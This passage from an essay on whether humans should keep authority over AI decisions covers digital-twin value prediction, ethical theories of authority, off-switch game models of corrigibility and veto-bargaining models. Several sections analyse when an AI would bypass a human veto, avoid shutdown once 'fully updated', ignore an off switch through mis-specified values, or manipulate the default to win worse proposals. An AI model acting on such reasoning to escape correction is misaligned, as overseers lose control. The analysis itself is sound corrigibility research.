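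That calculation holds only if the AI behaves the same way when nobody is checking, future cases resemble the sampled ones and people's values stay the same. The DeepMind group's worries about deception, drift and changing values concern these conditions. They are good reasons to repeat the checks, and to have people do them as long as no other check is trustworthy, but they do not show that no other check ever will be. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Human-AI Complementarity*, the paper version of the work, that verification gets harder as AI takes on more challenging tasks. Whether human overseers judge well in practice is also a separate question from whether someone must judge.

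Neither side says much about authority. The DeepMind group comes closest in its reservations about "AI paternalism", in which the AI assumes it knows best and ignores people who disagree. That objection would still apply to an AI whose predictions had passed every check. But the group allows that such paternalism may sometimes be appropriate for safety, and it does not say what would give people the right to have their disagreement count.

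### How well models predict individual people

How soon AI could predict people's values well enough to replace asking them is partly an empirical question. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the model matched the person's answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for random guessing. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own first answers 81 percent of the time, so the model was about 85 percent as accurate as they were. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology was 71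 percent as accurate.

A high score of this kind can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 95 of every 100 patients accept blood transfusions. A program that predicts acceptance for everyone is right 95 percent of the time, but it is wrong about all five patients who refuse, whose wishes the hospital most needs to know.

Later studies looked for this weakness in "digital twins", language models given detailed information about a person so they can answer in that person's place. Much of this work uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the first twins built from it predicted people's answers with 71.7 percent accuracy, about 88 percent of the accuracy people achieved in matching their own earlier answers.

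Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a particular article. The researchers scored accuracy by how close the digital twin's answer was to the person's, from 0 for answers at opposite ends of the scale to 1 for a perfect match.

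| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of answers about personality, thinking and economic choices to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy, and the difference could be due to chance. The correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers, did improve. But at 0.20 it is weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

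Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain where the accuracy comes from. They divide a person's answer into parts:

answer = average answer to that question + the person's stable difference from the average + noise

In all four public datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Some participants in one dataset, Twin-2K-500, answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Among them, 61 percent of the variance in people's differences from the average was stable, so most of it was not random noise that no model could predict. The language model's predictions accounted for about 5 percent of the variance.

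Most of the stable part was specific to the question. Someone may like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, and a general description of her won't reveal either. The model recovered about a tenth of that part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent. So asking someone about a particular matter was still the best way to learn what she wanted.

This limit may not be permanent, for two reasons. First, the language model did much better on ten questions about support for policies, where it recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part, compared with under 1 percent on the other questions, so political values may be among the easier things to predict. Second, a simple statistical model that had seen other participants' answers to the same questions accounted for 15 percent of the variance using the same personal records, so the records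 contained information that the language model did not use.

A newer model has used more of this information. In a revised version of their study, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 both the interviews and survey answers. This simulation agreed with the real person 73 percent of the time and with a simulation of no particular person 64 percent of the time. A simulation given only demographic facts agreed with the real person 61 percent of the time and with the simulation of no particular person 75 percent of the time. People agreed with their own earlier answers 80 percent of the time. The improvement comes partly from looking up answers, because the interviews directly answered about one in ten of the questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more.

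The same simulation did no better than guessing the average for everyone when it predicted how people would behave in games where they shared money with strangers or trusted strangers with it. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a language model trained on past waves of the General Social Survey that predicted individuals' missing answers well, but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey. This supports the DeepMind group's point about new situations for current models, though not for all future ones.

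Public policy needs the collective answer more than any individual's, and these models predict averages best. But Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer still missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which is about as accurate as asking ten people at random. A town that could hold a vote on its noise curfew would not ask ten random residents instead. Steiner's proposal would require a model to predict what a committee decides after hearing arguments and deliberating, which none of these studies tested.

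### Why a prediction is not a choice

Even if the models do become that good, predicting a decision is different from making it. An opinion poll that had never been wrong, and that predicted every late change of mind, would still not elect anyone, because the vote is what changes who is entitled to govern. Similarly, correctly predicting that a colleague will resign on Friday does not end her employment.

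Medicine has the most developed debate about this difference, because hospitals often have to act for patients who cannot choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when key decisions come up. Relatives who decide for them are wrong about what the patient would want in about a third of cases. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a proposal to predict a patient's choice with a language model trained on her own writings and records. Two critics of the idea, Starke and Jox, have since developed an early prototype with colleagues. Its accuracy was up to 70.6 percent, at least as good as typical estimates for relatives.

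The case for replacing humans as a source of information about values is strong here, because nobody can ask the patient what she wants. That also makes the prediction hard to check. If she dies, she can't confirm it, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors on healthy people with hypothetical cases, and where possible on people who are about to lose capacity. They admit that these tests don't fully solve the problem, which affects relatives' guesses just as much.

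*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, the original proposal, says that one way to respect a patient's autonomy is to "get the right answer", the one she would have given, so a better predictor would respect her autonomy more. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* contrasts two ideas of autonomy that doctors may hold. If autonomy is authenticity, a decision respects the patient when it fits her preferences, and prediction can help. If autonomy is sovereignty, she must form and express the decision herself, and neither a prediction nor a relative's guess can meet that requirement.

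Funer and Hempeler accept predictors as a fallback but rank them below an advance directive, a document in which a patient gives instructions before losing capacity. They do so partly because a directive is better evidence, and partly because directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary", as the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock wrote. A patient who signs one makes a decision, just as someone who makes a promise takes on an obligation and does more than report an intention. If directives were only evidence, a hospital could set one aside whenever its predictor became more reliable than the document. Because the patient has decided, the hospital needs a different kind of reason to set the directive aside, such as that she did not understand what she was signing.

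Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that keeps these contributions separate. A predictor could draft a directive while the patient is still competent, and she could then edit or approve it. The AI would supply most of the information about her values, and she would check it and turn it into a decision. This might take her a few minutes, but if she signed without reading the draft, it would be a decision in form only.

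### Being right and being in charge

A patient deciding about her own body is the easiest case for value authority. Most of the decisions people might want to keep from AI, from immigration policy to whether to halt a powerful system, also affect others, and political philosophers have long argued over whether those who know best should make them. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, uses the term "epistocracy" for a regime in which they do. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument for it:

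1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If so, those who know the answers should rule.
4. Therefore the elite should rule.

The argument works the same way with an AI in place of the elite. Schneier's defence of the human role amounts to denying step 1, since he holds that value conflicts have no single right answer. This is risky because some answers to value questions do seem worse than others. If people's only claim to decide is that nobody can be right, they lose that claim wherever an AI turns out to be right. One of Schneier's readers similarly objected that once a society has chosen how to combine its members' values, there probably is a best answer, and AI may find it more easily than people can.

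The American philosopher David Estlund rejects step 3 instead. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do, but he denies that this gives them authority over everyone else. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" This is a stronger defence of human authority than Schneier's because it holds even if the question has an answer and the AI gets it right.

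It does require an account of what makes anyone the boss, as Estlund accepted in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argued that because some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates know best, it is wrong to expect everyone to accept their rule on that ground. In his view, superior knowledge can justify authority only if the claim to it is generally acceptable, leaving aside crazy objections. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy is right.

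Caplan is right that majority rule needs a justification too. But Estlund's test still gives a reason to refuse authority to today's AI systems, because people can reasonably doubt their judgment about values when nobody can reliably check it. If public checks became so good that no reasonable person could doubt an AI's superior judgment, its claim to authority might pass the test. So even on Estlund's view, authority depends partly on verification, although the AI's skill would never be enough unless people generally accepted it.

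His question also applies to the humans who hold a veto. An engineer who can stop an AI system used by millions of people does not get the right to decide for them by being human, any more than the AI gets it by being clever. She needs some other basis for that right, such as appointment by a body that answers to those users. Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses a reply to Estlund by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who agrees that expertise alone does not entitle anyone to power over others. Brennan argues that incompetence can still be a reason to deny people such power, and he would exclude badly informed voters for that reason. If he is right, a human whose vetoes harmed other people through ignorance could lose her authority, though her loss would not entitle the AI to it.

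Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave knowledge a larger role. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authority should serve the people under it. *The Service Conception* sets out its main condition, the "normal justification thesis", which is that a person would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to her if she let the authority guide her. A patient who wants to get well has reason to take the right dose of a drug. If she would get the dose right more often by following a pharmacist than by working it out herself, that counts in favour of following him even when she disagrees. There would be a stronger case for following an AI that got the dose right more often than the pharmacist.

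On its own, this condition would give AI more and more authority as it improved. But Raz adds an "independence condition", which requires that acting on the right reasons matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. Setting a drug dose usually meets this condition, but choosing whom to marry usually does not. Someone might well have a happier marriage if an AI chose her husband, and still have good reason to choose for herself. The patient who refuses blood can likewise claim that she has good reason to decide on her own treatment.

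Estlund and Raz disagree about how much being right counts, but neither thinks it settles every question of who decides. Raz's account is harder to apply to a whole society, where one person's choice binds another. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. A citizen may get better laws from an expert ruler and still object that she and her neighbours had no say. Raz's exception could cover her objection if deciding together has the same kind of value as deciding for oneself, but this extends his idea and many would dispute it.

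Applying Raz's exception also means accepting worse outcomes, and the loss grows with the AI's skill. In the earlier example, refusing blood raised the patient's risk of death from 2 percent to 5 percent. If better AI cut the risk of the operation with a transfusion to 0.5 percent, the same refusal would add 4.5 percentage points instead of 3. She would still have the right to refuse, because the risk is hers. But when an official vetoes an AI's plan for a vaccination campaign, the harm falls on other people. The more lives the plan would have saved, the stronger the official's reason must be for letting human judgment prevail.

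## When an AI that serves humans would leave them a veto

A right to refuse an AI's plan protects nobody if the AI can carry out the plan anyway. Engineers can build in an off switch, but a capable AI with almost any goal has some reason to keep people from using it. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The AI has this reason even if it doesn't care about survival for its own sake, because it has to keep running to achieve its goal.

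Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) asked whether the same holds for an AI whose only aim is to give a human what she wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, they found that such an AI would leave the switch alone as long as it was unsure what she wanted and expected her to choose well. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. This one would be corrigible because of its aim, without any special rule. But an AI that keeps learning about people may stop doubting what they want and come to see their choices as worse than its own.

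### The moves and the payoffs

The game has a human, an AI and one proposed action. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. She knows U, but the AI has only beliefs about it. The AI aims to get the best result for her. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0 to her. Or it can tell her what it proposes and wait for her to allow the action or switch the AI off.

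| The AI's move | Result if she would refuse | Result if she would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for her decision | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Compared with acting at once, waiting changes the result only when she refuses. It helps if the action was bad and hurts if it was good. Let p(U) be the probability that she allows an action of value U, and let E stand for the average over the AI's beliefs. Waiting then gives E[p(U)U]. An AI that did not wait would act if E[U] was positive and switch itself off otherwise, so it would get whichever is larger, E[U] or 0. The difference is its incentive to defer:

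incentive to defer = E[p(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Theorem 1 of the paper covers a human who allows an action exactly when it is good for her. The AI's incentive to leave her a veto is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because she blocks every bad action and no good ones. The result holds however confident the AI is. An AI that is 99.9 percent sure she will like its plan loses nothing by asking, and it gains in the cases where the plan is bad.

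Corollary 1 covers an AI that is certain of U. Such an AI gains nothing by waiting, because it would learn nothing from her decision. Waiting is still as good as the alternatives if she never errs, but if there is any chance she will refuse an action the AI knows to be good, an AI that serves her does better by going ahead.

The AI has an incentive to wait only if her choice depends on what she wants. If only lightning could trip the switch, p would be the same for good and bad actions, and waiting would give p times E[U], which is never more than the AI could get without waiting. So the AI in this game waits only for value information.

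### How often the human may be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do, and a toddler is unlikely to recognise a fault or respond to it sensibly. Most cases fall between the toddler and a human who never errs, and an illustration with invented numbers shows when an AI would leave the human a veto.

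Suppose an AI believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. A human who always chose rightly would stop the bad cases and leave 9, so her veto adds 2. Now suppose that she errs at rate *e*. Some of her errors are *false vetoes*, refusals of something acceptable that would have done good. The rest are *missed vetoes*, approvals of something she should have refused. Waiting then gives

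0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

and her veto adds 2 − 11e. It stops paying when *e* reaches 2/11, or about 18 percent. Of the 11 points, 9 come from false vetoes and only 2 from missed ones, because good proposals are so much more common than bad ones. Even a human who never let a bad action through would do more harm than good if she refused more than 22 percent of the good ones.

A better AI, which proposes a harmful action only 1 percent of the time, leaves her far less room for error.

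| Chance that the action is harmful | Added by a faultless veto | Added by a human who errs 5% of the time | Error rate at which the veto stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2 | +1.45 | about 18% |
| 1% | +0.2 | −0.3 | about 2% |
| 0% | 0 | −0.5 | 0% |

The human who errs 5 percent of the time is equally skilled in every row. Her veto goes from useful to harmful because the AI makes fewer bad proposals for her to stop, just as a person who corrects a machine's answers stops helping once the machine is accurate enough. Here, though, the score measures what the human herself wants. The size of the harm also matters. If the 1 percent of actions that are bad each lost her 200 instead of 20, a faultless veto would again add 2, and she could err about 17 percent of the time before her veto stopped helping.

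*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that, whatever the AI believes, five numbers determine whether it would leave humans a veto: the chance that its proposed action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case.

Real people probably err less when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human of that kind. If the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they find that

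incentive to defer = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here p′(U) measures how quickly her willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and a correction is any case in which she overrules the AI's best guess. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if corrections came at random. So the veto is worth more when the AI is less certain and her choices follow the action's value more closely, and less when the AI already has strong grounds for acting or stopping.

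In the paper's simulations, making the AI more doubtful than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait, but the AI also achieved less for the human, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from. Common methods can also produce too little doubt. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) simulated 1,000 cases in which an AI learned a human's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. Learners that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, but a learner that kept only its best guess never did. Benavoli and colleagues treat keeping only the best guess as equivalent to using an ordinary neural network.

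### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth to her, which means she knows both what she wants and what the action will do. People who supervise a capable AI often won't know what its actions will do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that each side sees only part of the situation.

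In the main example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code for the job, and only it can tell which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
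| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she allows it. The average over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI can do better by running the older code without asking and waiting only when it has the newer code. The older code then gives +3 or −1. With the newer code, the human still refuses on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, which gives 0 or +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even though the AI wants exactly what she wants and she reasons perfectly, it bypasses her half of the time, because she can't see which code it has and would refuse the older code on the machine where it works. Asking her still helps in the other half, since an AI that decided everything alone would average only 1/2.

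Garber and colleagues then consider cases where one side's observations are redundant, meaning that they reveal nothing about the situation beyond what the other side's observations already reveal. If the human's observations are redundant, there is a best joint strategy in which the AI never waits, and if the AI's are redundant, there is one in which it always waits (Proposition 4.3). The original game is an example of the second case, because the human knows everything the AI knows and also knows U.

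What the human wants is part of the situation, so the proposition applies separately to her skill and to her values. In the earlier example of the patient who refuses blood transfusions, the AI may know everything medically relevant about her operation while she knows no medicine, so she can't improve its forecast of her survival. But if only she knows that she would refuse blood, an AI that serves her has reason to wait for her answer. A human who can't improve the AI's work can therefore still have a useful veto, as long as she knows something about her own preferences that the AI doesn't. She must also know enough about the proposal to see that it conflicts with those preferences. The patient would approve the operation if nobody told her that it involved a transfusion.

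Her veto loses this value once the AI can predict her answer from her file. The studies of digital twins suggest that AI is still some way from doing this for individual people, but it could become possible on some subjects before others. An AI might be able to predict what someone wants from a train booking long before it can predict what she wants at the end of her life.

The human can also make her own knowledge redundant by sharing it. Garber and colleagues show that if she can tell the AI everything she has observed, there is again a best strategy in which the AI never defers to her. There is also a best strategy in which the AI always defers, provided it can tell her everything it has observed. This result alone gives no reason to prefer one arrangement over the other.

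Garber and colleagues found that, in the cases in between, a better-informed human can get less deference. In a variant of the file example, there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code. When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best by always waiting, and the average result is 1. When she sees the full number, the AI does best by running one type of code without asking and waiting only with the other, and the average rises to 4/3. She can then infer from the AI's waiting which type of code it has, and block only the one disastrous combination. Taking information away from the AI can also make it wait less. How often an AI defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves people, and a designer who tries to increase deference by changing who knows what may reduce it.

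### An AI that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because an AI with other sources of information might have reason to use them before letting anyone switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute builds on this point in an objection he calls the problem of "fully updated deference".

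An AI that is unsure what people want may prefer being switched off to guessing, since the people will at least go on to pursue the right thing. But it may do better to stay on, learn what they want by observing them, and act on that. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to avoid being switched off before then. In the worked example, an AI that could find out for itself whether the action was worth +10 or −20 would get the full 9. A faultless human veto would then add nothing, and a human who erred 5 percent of the time would lower the result by 0.45, because she would refuse some good actions and have no bad ones to stop.

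If the AI learns correctly, people get the outcomes they want, but it may learn the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this danger with an AI whose designers have mistakenly given it the goal of filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is and is willing to learn, but nothing people could tell it about colours would give it a reason to stop making paperclips.

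In an exchange with Yudkowsky that the article also printed, Russell replied that the paperclip AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out every other goal from the start. He said an AI that began with a wide range of possibilities would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If its final estimate were slightly off and people got 99.9 percent of the possible value, he added, they would probably still do far better than on their own.

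Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the possibilities that remain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write down would leave this average far from what they value. He also argued that even a perfect rule would produce an AI that people could not stop, though it would be safe to leave alone.

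Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9 percent figure doesn't settle this, because he stipulates that the small error does little harm, which Yudkowsky doubts. They disagree less about the veto itself than they seem to. Russell accepts that an AI already certain of what the human will decide is indifferent between asking her and going ahead. Neither thinks uncertainty gives a fully informed AI a positive reason to wait.

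### An AI that is wrong about what it knows

An ordinary programming mistake is enough to produce the kind of AI Yudkowsky fears. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where an AI learns a human's goals from what she does. CIRL is the framework behind the off-switch game.

In Carey's example, the AI knows the human's values except for one number, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is really worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. But there is a 10 percent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the AI believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, and both are better than the safe action or shutting down. So the AI can believe everything she tells it about θ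 and still take the risky action.

The sign error and θ = 1 occur together in 5 percent of cases, so the loss of 50 lowers her expected payoff by 2.5, while the most she can ever gain is 2. Whatever she does, she should expect to lose by using this AI, and adding an off switch that it may decide to ignore doesn't help. If a fixed rule makes the AI obey the off switch, she can expect to gain 0.9 by recommending the safe action and ordering a shutdown whenever the AI ignores her recommendation. Even the fixed rule fails in Carey's model if the AI can avoid the situations in which the rule applies.

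Carey points out that people want an off switch for when all other assurances have failed. The theorems about deference apply to an AI whose beliefs about human values are sound, so they are least informative about that case. He would rather rely on one small piece of code that engineers can verify than on all of the AI's beliefs about value being correct.

Ordinary overconfidence does similar damage in the worked example. Suppose the AI puts the chance of harm at 1 percent when it is really 10 percent, and the human errs 5 percent of the time. The AI calculates that her veto would lower the expected value of each decision by 0.3, so it goes ahead without her. In fact the veto would raise it by 1.45. A veto matters most for verifying the AI's values when the AI is confident and wrong, which is also when the AI in the off-switch game has the least incentive to leave the veto in place.

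Part of this overconfidence comes from how an AI interprets people's actions, and designers may be able to reduce it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. One placement is the only good next step towards the shape the human wants, but it is also one of two equally good next steps towards the other shape. A robot that assumes she is working as if alone treats this placement as two-to-one evidence for her shape. If the robot initially gave her shape a probability of 20 percent, it raises that to 33 percent and still builds the other one. Whenever its initial confidence in the wrong shape is above two thirds, no move she makes can stop it.

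Their alternative robot assumes that she chooses her moves knowing how it will interpret them. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have made the other move, so the robot takes the placement as a clear signal. For the class of tasks they study, the robot can identify her goal from a single move, whatever it believed before. This is an improvement, but it works only if her goal is among those the robot considers possible. It would not help with Carey's sign error, where the AI has misunderstood what every possible goal is worth.

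### When asking has a cost

The original game has no penalty for asking the human. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that its main results need this assumption. Benavoli and colleagues find the same in their version, where an AI that is certain what the human wants never defers to her once messages carry any penalty, even if she is always right. An uncertain AI defers only if it expects to gain more than the penalty for asking. If that penalty were 0.5 per question in the worked example, a faultless veto would still be worth 1.5 when the chance of harm was 10 percent, but would lose 0.3 when the chance was 1 percent.

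When questions burden the human, an AI has a reason to ask fewer of them, but not to ignore an order to stop. The off-switch game doesn't separate acting without asking from ignoring an order, because an AI that doesn't wait has bypassed the human for good. Outside the game, an assistant could book a train ticket without asking and still cancel it when told to. Most people would prefer that to an assistant that asked before every trivial step. The distinction disappears for actions that nobody can undo, because an order to stop would come too late.

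An AI may have less reason to switch off in a game with many rounds than in a game with one. If its first proposal in a 100-round game is bad, switching off gives up 99 later chances to be useful, so it may do better to stay on, do nothing for a round and then suggest something else. Giving the human a third option, rejecting the proposal but leaving the AI on, removes much of the conflict. If she chooses well, she will then order a shutdown only when the AI has nothing worthwhile left to offer.

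An AI can have more to lose by waiting for human approval when other AI systems are involved. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether AIs that would each defer on their own still do so when they interact. If two rivals' systems each expect the other to act without asking, the one that waits loses an advantage. Both may then stop waiting, although neither would have done so alone.

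### Deference that does not depend on doubt

In all these models, the human keeps her veto only while the AI estimates that it has something to learn from her. Clark (2026) argues more generally in *The Veto Variable* that an AI can value human welfare without valuing the human veto. People who want the veto to last therefore have reason to look for designs in which the AI defers on some other basis.

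*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists two older proposals beside uncertainty, *indifference* and *ignorance*. Under indifference, designers adjust the AI's reward so that it gains nothing either way from a shutdown. Under ignorance, the AI behaves as if a shutdown would never happen. The review reports that researchers have used indifference to build variants of popular learning algorithms that do not learn to prevent interruptions. However, a small change in incentives can undo indifference. In one of Carey's examples, the AI accepts shutdown when avoiding it would leave the AI slightly worse off, but not when avoiding it would leave the AI slightly better off.

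A newer proposal makes deference a goal in itself and ranks it first. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the AI's single measure of success with five, which cover deferring to humans, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. Deference is weighted so heavily that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. An AI built this way would wait even if it were certain what the human wanted, because its reason for waiting doesn't depend on learning anything. Nayebi proves that such an AI is corrigible in the partially observable off-switch game, and extends the guarantee to several steps and to cases where the AI has learned each of the five measures with a small error. The proof doesn't show that training will produce such an AI, and Carey's sign error would be as damaging in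 the measure of deference as anywhere else. But deference may be easier to get right, and to check, than everything that people value.

Such a design gives up some of what the uncertain AI would achieve for people. Suppose the human in the worked example errs 30 percent of the time. An AI that cared only about results would act without her and get 7 on average, while one that put deference first would wait and get 5.7. People might accept the loss of 1.3 because the 7 is only the AI's estimate, which could be wrong in a way that neither side has noticed.

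Humans might also want a veto because they think the decision is theirs. The off-switch models leave out this value authority, since they give an action the same payoff whether the human allowed it or the AI acted without asking her. A patient who woke up to find that her doctors had correctly guessed her wishes without asking might well think she had lost something.

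## What a veto is worth when its holder knows less than the proposer

In the off-switch game, the AI's goal is to give the human what she wants, so it leaves her a veto when the veto serves her. But people mostly want a veto in case the AI has other goals. Such an AI would choose the proposals that best serve its own goals among those she wouldn't veto, and it would often know more than she does about their effects. Political scientists and economists have studied this situation for almost fifty years, with school superintendents, doctors and managers as the proposers.

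### What happens after a refusal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) provides the basic model. An official proposes a budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the law prescribes what happens instead, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The official wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps because he believes in the service, as a school superintendent may. He knows what the voters want. Nobody else can make a proposal, so the voters cannot hold out for a better one.

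With one human and one proposer, the model's possible outcomes are points on a line. Let the human's ideal outcome be 0 and the proposer's 10, and let each care only about how close the result is to their own ideal. Without a veto, the proposer would choose 10. If the human has a veto and her refusal leaves the outcome at −8, she will accept anything up to 8, because 8 is as close to 0 as −8, so the proposer asks for 8 and gets it. If her refusal leaves the outcome at −1, he gets only 1.

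| Default | The most she will accept | What the proposer obtains | How much closer to her ideal than without a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| −8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The human has the same veto in every row and uses it equally well. At −8 and −1, she ends up as far from her ideal as if she had refused, and the proposer gets the whole gain from the agreement. The veto guarantees only that she does no worse than the default, so how much it protects her depends on the default.

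Losing skill can weaken a veto that people hold to protect their values, even though their right to refuse and their judgment about values may be as good as before. While people can still run a power grid by hand, refusing an AI's plan for it means a day of less efficient operation. Once nobody can, refusing may mean a blackout. The default has then moved from −1 towards −8, and the AI can get people to accept much more that they dislike. One remedy is to keep a tolerable fallback, such as the last plan that people approved or an older system that they still know how to run.

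Oregon's school budgets provide some evidence that the default matters this much. Under the state's old rules, the amount a school district could spend without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916, and in many districts it was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that voters in districts with a low default would approve larger budgets, because rejecting one could leave the schools with nothing. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a low default.

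Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters can be better off if an official may levy some tax without asking them, because refusing a proposal then no longer leaves them with nothing. They called this conclusion seemingly perverse. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal warned that requiring every government programme's budget to be justified from zero might strengthen the agencies this was meant to discipline. Similarly, if an essential AI system is switched off unless its overseers approve its next plan, they might approve a worse plan than they would if refusal kept the old one running.

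In the model, the law fixes the default, and the proposer cannot change it. An AI that ran the grid might be able to change the default, for instance by recommending year after year that the operator cut the budget for manual controls.

The proposer also has to know what the human will accept. He asks for 8 because he knows she would refuse 9. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, by Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, studies a proposer who is unsure of this. He can often do better by offering a menu of options than by making a single proposal, and the person with the veto may even get her ideal outcome. His uncertainty protects her, and that protection would disappear if the proposer were an AI that could predict people's answers. Better information about people's values helps an AI that wants to serve them, but it also helps an AI with its own aims find the proposal it likes best among those people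 would accept.

Finally, a proposer may be able to make more than one proposal. This matters most when a committee holds the veto and decides by majority. In the following invented example, three members share a budget of 9 million, and a manager who starts with nothing makes one proposal after another. Each approved proposal becomes the default for the next.

| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Manager | Who gains and approves |
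|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | A and C |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | B and C |

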